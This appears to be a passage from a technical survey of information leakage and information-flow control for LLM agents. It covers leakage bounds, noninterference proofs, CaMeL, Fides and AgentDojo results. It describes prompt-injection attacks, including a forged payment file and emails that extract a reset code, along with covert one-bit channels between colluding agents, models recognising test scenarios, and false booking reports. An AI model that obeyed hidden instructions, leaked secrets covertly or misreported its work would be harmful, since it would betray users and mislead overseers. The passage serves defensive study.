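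Both limits assume that nothing else carries a signal. The timing of a reply, the number of messages and any shared files must be either counted or kept independent of the secret. Eisenach and colleagues state that L3M does not yet enforce a leakage budget.

This approach gives little protection for free text, because a message limited to 50 bytes can still carry 400 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit encryption key. A two-slot menu can leak at most 1 bit, but how well that protects a secret depends on the secret's size. If the secret is which of 1,000 equally likely companies is interviewing the user, one offer can raise a colleague's chance of guessing it from 0.1% to at most 0.2%. If the secret is whether there is an interview at all, the 1-bit limit guarantees nothing, because a yes-or-no secret contains at most 1 bit.

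### Estimating leakage from samples

When an agent writes free text, a tester has to estimate its leakage. The Bayes vulnerability after an observation is the success rate of the best possible guesser, so one approach is to train a guesser:

1. Run the agent on secrets drawn from the prior, and record each secret with the resulting output.
2. Train a program to predict the secret from the output.
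3. Measure how often it is right on new runs.

Apart from sampling error, this success rate is a lower bound on the vulnerability, because no program can beat the best possible guesser. A high rate is evidence of a leak, but a low rate may only mean that the program guesses poorly.

The simplest guesser counts how often each output came from each secret. For an output it has never seen, it can only pick the secret with the highest prior. In the earlier example, the assistant draws from one set of a million messages for interviews and a separate set for meetings. After 1,000 training runs for each reason, the guesser has seen only about 0.1% of each set. It is right about 50.05% of the time on new messages, which looks like no leak even though every message reveals the reason. Testing the guesser on its own training messages would cause the opposite error, because it would score almost 100%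 even if the assistant ignored the reason.

Cherubin and colleagues' tool, F-BLEAU, also uses nearest-neighbour guessers, which treat an unfamiliar output like the most similar outputs in the training data. On artificial systems whose true leakage they knew, they measured how many examples each method needed for an accurate estimate:

| System | Counting | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, similar outputs tend to share a secret | 35,016 | 333 |
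| 100 secrets, 100 outputs, no pattern | 10,070 | 10,070 |
| 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs, designed so that similar outputs mislead | 22,908 | 29,863 |

No method is best for every system, and none can guarantee an accurate estimate from a finite sample. Cherubin and colleagues derive this from the No Free Lunch theorem, by which all learning methods have the same average performance on unseen cases across all possible distributions. They recommend running several methods and using the one that converges fastest. A tester does not know a real agent's true leakage, and so cannot tell whether an estimate that has stopped changing is still too low.

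For text, the tester also has to decide what counts as similar, because a guesser that compares topics could miss a leak carried by punctuation. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) extends the approach to any adversary that a gain function can describe, so a tester could estimate how useful the assistant's messages are to the colleague who is thinking of telling the manager.

### Measurements on language models

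In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) estimated how much information each reply from a language model gives an attacker, and compared it with the number of queries that attacks needed. They tested seven models, and the attackers' goals included recovering hidden instructions and text that a model had been trained to forget.

For attacks that adapted to the model's replies, the number of queries was inversely proportional to the leakage per reply. This relationship has a slope of −1 on a logarithmic plot, and the measured slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks that did not adapt showed no such pattern.

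The number of queries depended on what the attacker could see:

| What the attacker sees | Approximate number of queries |
|---|---|
| The answer | 1,000 |
| The answer and the token probabilities | 100 |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | A few dozen |

Kaneko and Baldwin also give a formula for the minimum number of queries, log₂(1/ε) / I, where ε is the permitted chance of failure and I is the leakage per query in bits. This formula is wrong for yes-or-no secrets. If a reply reveals such a secret outright, I is 1 bit and one query is enough, but for ε = 1% the formula gives seven. For the leaking assistant and ε = 5%, it gives 48 offers, although a colleague needs only 20. The proof assumes that an attacker must collect log₂(1/ε) bits, but a yes-or-no secret contains at most 1 bit. A provider who used the formula to set a query limit could therefore allow too many queries. Fano's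 inequality gives a valid minimum of eight offers for the leaking assistant at the same ε.

The separate bound for secrets with many possible values, such as hidden instructions, does not have this problem, and the measured inverse relationship doesn't depend on the faulty proof. The leakage figures come from neural networks trained to find lower bounds on mutual information, so the true leakage could be higher.

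Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, test whether models can control what they reveal. A model receives a list of up to 12 words from one category and a secret word from the list. It must write a hint of at most five words that an ally who knows the secret will recognise, but that does not let an adversary work out the secret. For the secret word "hat", for example, "rabbit" is a good hint. Other language models play the ally, who picks the real hint from among five decoys, and the adversary, who guesses the word. Scores run from 0 (chance) to 100 (certainty):

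| Who wrote the hint | Utility to the ally | Leakage to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 91 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 |

With 12 words, a leakage score of 69 means the adversary gives the secret word a probability of about 72%, compared with about 39% for hints written by people. Gemini's hints leaked little but were also of little use to the ally, so its low leakage is not an achievement. When Gemma wrote a hint and then a second one based on it, its leakage fell from 59 to 26, but its utility also fell from 92 to 63.

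These scores measure leakage to particular guessers. The simulated adversaries' probabilities correlated only weakly (0.39) with human adversaries' guesses, and an adversary who had studied one model's hints might guess better than either. Newer models have replaced several of those tested.

### Whether a small leak means little harm

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting the number of bits may not limit the damage. The argument builds on a problem Butler Lampson described in 1973, in which a customer gives confidential data to a program and the program's owner receives a bill. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. Lampson suggested reducing the capacity of any such channel that cannot be removed.

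According to Schroeder de Witt, this advice assumes that the program will not use its remaining capacity for the most damaging fact. Two capable agents with enough shared knowledge could both work out which fact that is, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, without exchanging any messages about it. The program then only has to send the answer, which takes one bit. A limit on leakage therefore supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

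- The sender does not choose strategically what to reveal.
- The two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of that fact.

The scheduling assistant shows that meeting these conditions may not be enough. It could leak the interview without having a strategy or an agreement with the colleague, because an interview affects which slot suits the user. Its Shannon capacity of 0.092 bits is also far below the 1 bit of entropy in the hidden reason. But when it offers slot 11, the probability of an interview is 80%, which is high enough for the colleague to gain from telling the manager.

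A gain function can represent harm directly, so g-leakage seems to answer the objection. Schroeder de Witt replies that such an analysis fixes the gain function from outside, while strategic agents can choose which fact to send. This is a fair criticism of a calculation with one gain function, but the Miracle Theorem covers every non-negative gain function, including whichever one matches the agents' choice. The limit set by a menu also holds however the sender encodes its message. If the menu has two options, no choice of fact can more than double the receiver's expected gain.

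Doubling may still be too much, since it can turn a 50% suspicion into certainty. The theorem also excludes negative gains, and the colleague who might tell the manager could lose 150 points. To apply it, we can add 150 to every gain, which leaves the differences between actions unchanged. The colleague's expected gain before the offer is then 150 instead of 0, and afterwards it is at most 1.3 × 150 = 195. The leak is therefore worth at most 45 points to the colleague (the actual figure is 12.5). In general, if V is the expected gain before the observation and L is the largest possible loss:

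increase in expected gain ≤ (capacity − 1) × (V + L)

If the gain function measures harm to the user instead of the colleague's profit, the same formula gives an upper limit on the expected harm. Capacity therefore limits expected harm, but the limit rises in proportion to the stakes.

Schroeder de Witt's practical point therefore still holds for secrets of only about one bit, because a menu needs at least two options to be useful. A developer can get below 1 bit by adding randomness outside the model. Suppose ordinary software replaces the assistant's choice with a coin toss between the two slots 90% of the time. The multiplicative capacity is then at most 1.1 whatever the model does, so a colleague's chance of guessing the reason can rise from 50% to at most 55%. However, the assistant's choice is then used in only one offer out of ten. The software must also repeat its first offer if the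 colleague asks again, because fresh coin tosses would let the colleague average out the randomness.

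## Proving noninterference for the software around the model

A fixed menu limits how much an agent can leak but doesn't prevent it from leaking. A developer can go further and prove that the software around the model never lets protected data influence a given output, whatever the model does. The proof treats the model as an unknown source of random text, so it needs no test runs or token probabilities and remains valid if the developer switches models.

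### Labels and the flows they must catch

Such software labels each piece of data, as the agent Fides does. Costa and colleagues use labels for who may read the data and integrity labels for whether it came from a trusted source. When the software combines data, the result gets the join of the labels, the least restrictive label that respects all of them. Secret data combined with public data is secret, and trusted data combined with untrusted data is untrusted. If the user and a manager may read one text, and the user and a colleague may read another, only the user may read a text made from both.

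Joins handle explicit flows, in which a program copies protected data into an output. Information can also flow through the program's decisions:

`slot := 10; if reason = "interview" then slot := 11`

This program copies nothing from the reason into the slot, but the slot still reveals the reason. To catch such implicit flows, the software also labels the current point in the program. This label is secret inside the "then" branch because the condition is secret, so every value the branch produces becomes secret too. Skipping the branch also leaks information, because a slot that is still 10 reveals an ordinary meeting. Software that tracks only the steps the program executes would miss this leak.

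### A programming language for agents

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, present LLMbda, a small programming language that applies these rules to a whole agent, including any code the model writes. It has four operations for conversations with a model:

- **Send** adds a message to the conversation.
- **Receive** samples the model's reply and adds it too.
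- **Fork** runs part of the program on a temporary copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- **Clear** empties the conversation.

Each conversation carries the join of the labels of all the messages sent to it, and the model's reply inherits that label. If the reply is code, the code runs under the same label. Anything the model writes after reading a secret is therefore labeled secret. Before a sensitive action, the program can check a value's label and stop the run if the label is too restrictive.

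Suppose the scheduling assistant's program marks the reasons in the calendar as secret. If the program puts the full calendar into the conversation, the model's offer becomes secret and the check before sending blocks it. The program can instead fork the conversation, clear the fork, and give the model only the request and the free and busy slots. The offer is then public and can go to the colleague. This works only if the calendar stores and labels availability and reasons separately.

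LLMbda also stops the run if a branch that depends on a secret condition would change a public conversation. Otherwise, the absence of a message could reveal that the program had skipped the branch.

### The theorem

Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, apart from deliberate exceptions described below. Take two starting points that differ only in data hidden from an observer, and let μ and ν be the distributions of the results that the observer sees. Their totals can be below 1, because a run may continue forever or a label check may stop it. The theorem says that some distribution ω, also with a total of at most 1, satisfies

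μ(y) ≤ ω(y) and ν(y) ≤ ω(y) for every result y

Such an ω exists exactly when the sum of max(μ(y), ν(y)) over all results y is at most 1. This sum is the multiplicative capacity from the previous section. For the leaking assistant, it is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, so no LLMbda program could send its offers as public data. If a program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so the condition holds only if they are identical. The program can still toss coins, provided μ and ν remain identical.

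The proof constructs ω from a modified way of running the program, which skips any computation as soon as its label becomes too secret for the observer and substitutes an empty value:

1. Skipping never makes a visible result less likely, because it only removes steps at which the run could get stuck.
2. The modified run never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same distribution ω for both starting points.
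3. The probabilities in ω add up to at most 1.

"Termination-insensitive" means that a secret may still affect whether the run finishes. Suppose a program draws slot 10 with probability 0.6 and slot 11 with probability 0.4, without using the reason. If it has drawn slot 11 and the reason is an ordinary meeting, it then runs forever three times out of four:

| Hidden reason | Slot 10 | Slot 11 | No offer |
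|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Interview | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The larger entries for the two slots add up to 1, so the program satisfies the theorem. But it is four times as likely to offer slot 11 for an interview as for an ordinary meeting, and a colleague who notices that no offer has arrived knows the reason is an ordinary meeting. Garby and colleagues prove that the distance between the distributions of results is at most the average probability of no result, here 0.15. The distance would be 0.3 if it also counted the absence of an offer as something the colleague can observe. The developer can avoid this leak by computing the offer without using the reason, as in the forked conversation above.

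### What the theorem assumes, and what Lean checked

The theorem assumes nothing about the model's abilities or intentions, but it does assume that each reply depends only on the conversation the program sent. A provider that carried memory from one conversation to another would break this assumption. The developer must also label every data source correctly and check labels wherever data leaves. The theorem does not cover timing. It also excludes anything the model memorised during training, because the labels cover only the program's data. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their language treats all tools and data sources as part of the program, whereas a real agent interacts with outside services.

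Garby and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. They also proved in Lean that their interpreter, the software that runs LLMbda programs, produces each outcome with the probability that the language's definition assigns to it. This second proof assumes that the model's replies follow a fixed distribution. The verified interpreter is the one that calls the model, so no separate, unverified version is needed, but the proof does not cover the network request.

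*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses an existing language's type checker for a similar purpose. In one example, an agent may write only bibliography entries that come from a trusted database. The library gives these entries a special type whose values the agent's code cannot create, and the type checker rejects code that tries to write anything else. Zhou and colleagues stress that the guarantee requires the whole agent, including the code that retries failed steps, to be written in the checked language. This matters for LLMbda too, because unchecked software that restarts the program could repeat the small, one-bit leak through termination many times.

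### Two successful attacks on a verified agent

Useful agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, so LLMbda has an operation called "endorse" that relabels such data as trusted. For example, a program might let a model sort an untrusted email into one of eight categories and then endorse the category, which gives the sender at most 3 bits of influence. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement, which deliberately weakens the protection against untrusted influence, cannot weaken the protection of secrets.

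They tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. Randori's model writes a program for the user's task and practises on simulated data until the program works. Only then does the program run on the real data. The test combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and repeated each combination three times for each of three models, giving 1,296 attacked runs. Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL, an earlier defence, with its security policies on and off:

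| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 0 of 357 |

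Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so its totals are smaller. With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so the data can't distinguish Randori from CaMeL run without its policies.

The figure of two successful attacks in 1,296 runs overstates how thoroughly the labels were tested. In 873 of the runs, the attack needed an action that a program for the user's task would never contain, so writing the program before reading the data was usually enough to stop it. Only the other 423 runs really tested the labels. Both successes came from the same combination of task and attack, which succeeded in two of the three runs where GPT-5.2 faced it.

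In that task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent's program endorsed the contents because the task required it to act on them. The theorem still held because the program revealed no secret and the untrusted data influenced the payment only through an explicit endorsement. Labels record only where data came from, so they could not show that the request was fake. In tests with the other two models, removing endorsement blocked this attack, but task completion fell from 75% to 63% for Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% for MiMo-v2.5.

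### How Fides and CaMeL compare

Fides and CaMeL both use one model to plan and call tools, and a second model with no tools to read untrusted data and return answers. In Fides, the software can also store a tool's result in a variable. The planning model can pass this variable on without reading it, which keeps the result's label out of the model's context. The scheduling assistant's model could then choose a slot while the reasons stay hidden in a variable.

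| System | Does it track how secrets affect the program's decisions? | What is proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Fides | No | Explicit secrecy, for one fixed agent loop with any tools |
| CaMeL | Partly | No comparable theorem |
| LLMbda | Yes, except for whether the run finishes | Noninterference, for every program in the language |

A weaker guarantee can still be useful. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues report that under those policies it also completed more tasks than a basic agent, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

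*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and shows that the system keeps to its planned control flow. Untrusted data may still influence which planned branch the system takes, an influence that Garby and colleagues' theorem would rule out.

### Secure multi-execution

A developer can also enforce noninterference without tracking labels inside the program. Secure multi-execution runs the whole program once for each security level and gives each run only the inputs that its level may see. Algehed and Flanagan (2020), in *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, write this as

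ME[p](x) = the union over levels ℓ of p(x↓ℓ)@ℓ

where x↓ℓ is the part of the input x that level ℓ may see, and @ℓ keeps only the outputs meant for that level. With two levels, one run sees only public data and produces the public output. The other sees everything and produces the private output. The public output cannot depend on a secret because the run that produced it never received one.

For the scheduling assistant, the public run receives the request and the free and busy slots, and the colleague sees only its offer. The private run receives the full calendar, and its messages go only to the user. The public run offers slot 10 with the same probability whatever the reason. If that probability is 0.75, the colleague sees exactly what the assistant that ignores the reason would produce. Asking again reveals nothing more about the reason, whereas repeated questions can exhaust a leakage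 limit.

Algehed and Flanagan study deterministic programs. If such a program already satisfies noninterference and both the public and private runs finish, running it twice doesn't change its output. If an agent samples, the two runs can disagree. If each independently picks slot 10 with probability 0.75, they pick different slots 37.5% of the time, and the assistant might tell the user that it offered a slot it didn't offer. The developer can prevent this by passing the public run's offer to the private run, since public information may flow to the user.

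The public run also needs substitutes for the missing reasons, because a program that expects them might fail. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) describes a version that fills in default values, such as "busy" for every reason.

Two levels take about twice as much computation as one, and the amount can rise steeply when more people's data is involved. If ten people each have private data and an output may draw on any combination of it, there are 1,024 levels. Algehed and Flanagan prove that exponential growth in computation is unavoidable for any method that treats the program as a black box, guarantees noninterference and leaves programs that are already secure unchanged. A developer who only needs messages for a few known recipients can run the agent once for each recipient's authorised view.

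The assistant also becomes less useful. If every slot is taken, it can't offer to move an ordinary meeting while protecting the interview, because the two look the same in the public run. Pandey and colleagues list this loss and the extra run as the drawbacks of preventing leaks this way.

### Relative security

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) argues that noninterference is too strong for many useful agents. For example, a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability discloses private data on purpose. A developer can list what the assistant may disclose, as in the authorised view, but each task needs its own list.

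Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before the agent reads any untrusted content, and both use the same runtime monitor, which can block tool calls. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. A leak is a pair of runs with different secrets and the same attacker inputs in which the attacker sees different things. The agent is relatively secure if

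every pair of secrets that it leaks is also a pair that the reference agent leaks

The reference agent must start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker may send it different emails. Suppose an email says "send your calendar" and the agent obeys. This satisfies relative security, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar from the reference agent with a genuine meeting request. If the email also gets the agent to send a password reset code, the agent violates relative security, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

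Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence", a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. It guarantees relative security for every plan under these conditions:

- The fence withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could call, and never restores any of them.
- Each hidden instruction causes only one tool call.
- The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance, which does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. The content of the calls may depend on secrets.
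- The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing or any blocked calls. The theorem compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between reads.
- The run ends. The theorem also covers endless runs if the model cannot go on obeying hidden instructions forever.

The proof works because, once the fence is up, the monitor silently blocks every call that a hidden instruction causes, so the attacker sees only what the plan sends. The theorem also requires that the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor. Dongol checked the theory in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Lean, and generated the formal proofs with the help of Claude Code.

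A fence can prevent an agent from doing its job. If the scheduling assistant has to read an email before replying, withdrawing its sending tool prevents the reply. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the same tool. The user could instead approve the exact text of each reply. Dongol proves that this is secure when hidden instructions can only make the agent send messages and the model does not obey them forever, but an attacker who observes timing may still learn something.

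The basic definition can also accept a serious leak. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether one guess at a PIN is correct. For any two PINs, some guess distinguishes them, so an agent still counts as relatively secure even if an attacker tricks it into sending the whole PIN. Dongol defines a stricter version in which the reference agent's inputs cannot depend on the secrets. This version rejects the PIN leak, and the fence theorem satisfies it.

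The scheduling assistant's original leak can occur without an attacker. If the assistant's ordinary work makes its offers depend on the hidden reason, the reference agent has the same leak, so relative security does not rule it out. Dongol's disclosure theorem helps only after the developer has fixed that problem. If the reference agent's disclosures depend only on the free and busy slots, so do those of any agent that is relatively secure with respect to it. Dongol's paper does not cover probabilistic guarantees, so a developer would need a separate argument about the distribution of offers.

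### Test cues and false reports

These methods suit requirements that forbid an influence, such as a secret affecting a message or an untrusted web page affecting a payment. They can also enforce some consistency requirements. If a customer's name should not affect a decision, the developer can have the model decide in a run that never receives the name.

Developers can hide some signs of a test, such as a server name or an unusual date, in the same way, but they cannot hide the task. If the software treated the task as protected data, noninterference would prevent the agent's output from depending on it, so the agent could not do the task. This limit matters because models in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations often recognised sabotage scenarios from the situation itself.

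A proof of noninterference can't rule out deception either, but for a different reason. An assistant that reports "booked" after every attempt satisfies even the strictest noninterference, because its report doesn't depend on any input, yet the report is false whenever the booking fails. An honest report has to depend on the calendar tool's reply. Ordinary software could write the booking status directly from that reply, but a proof about labels would not stop the model from adding a false explanation based on information it was allowed to use.
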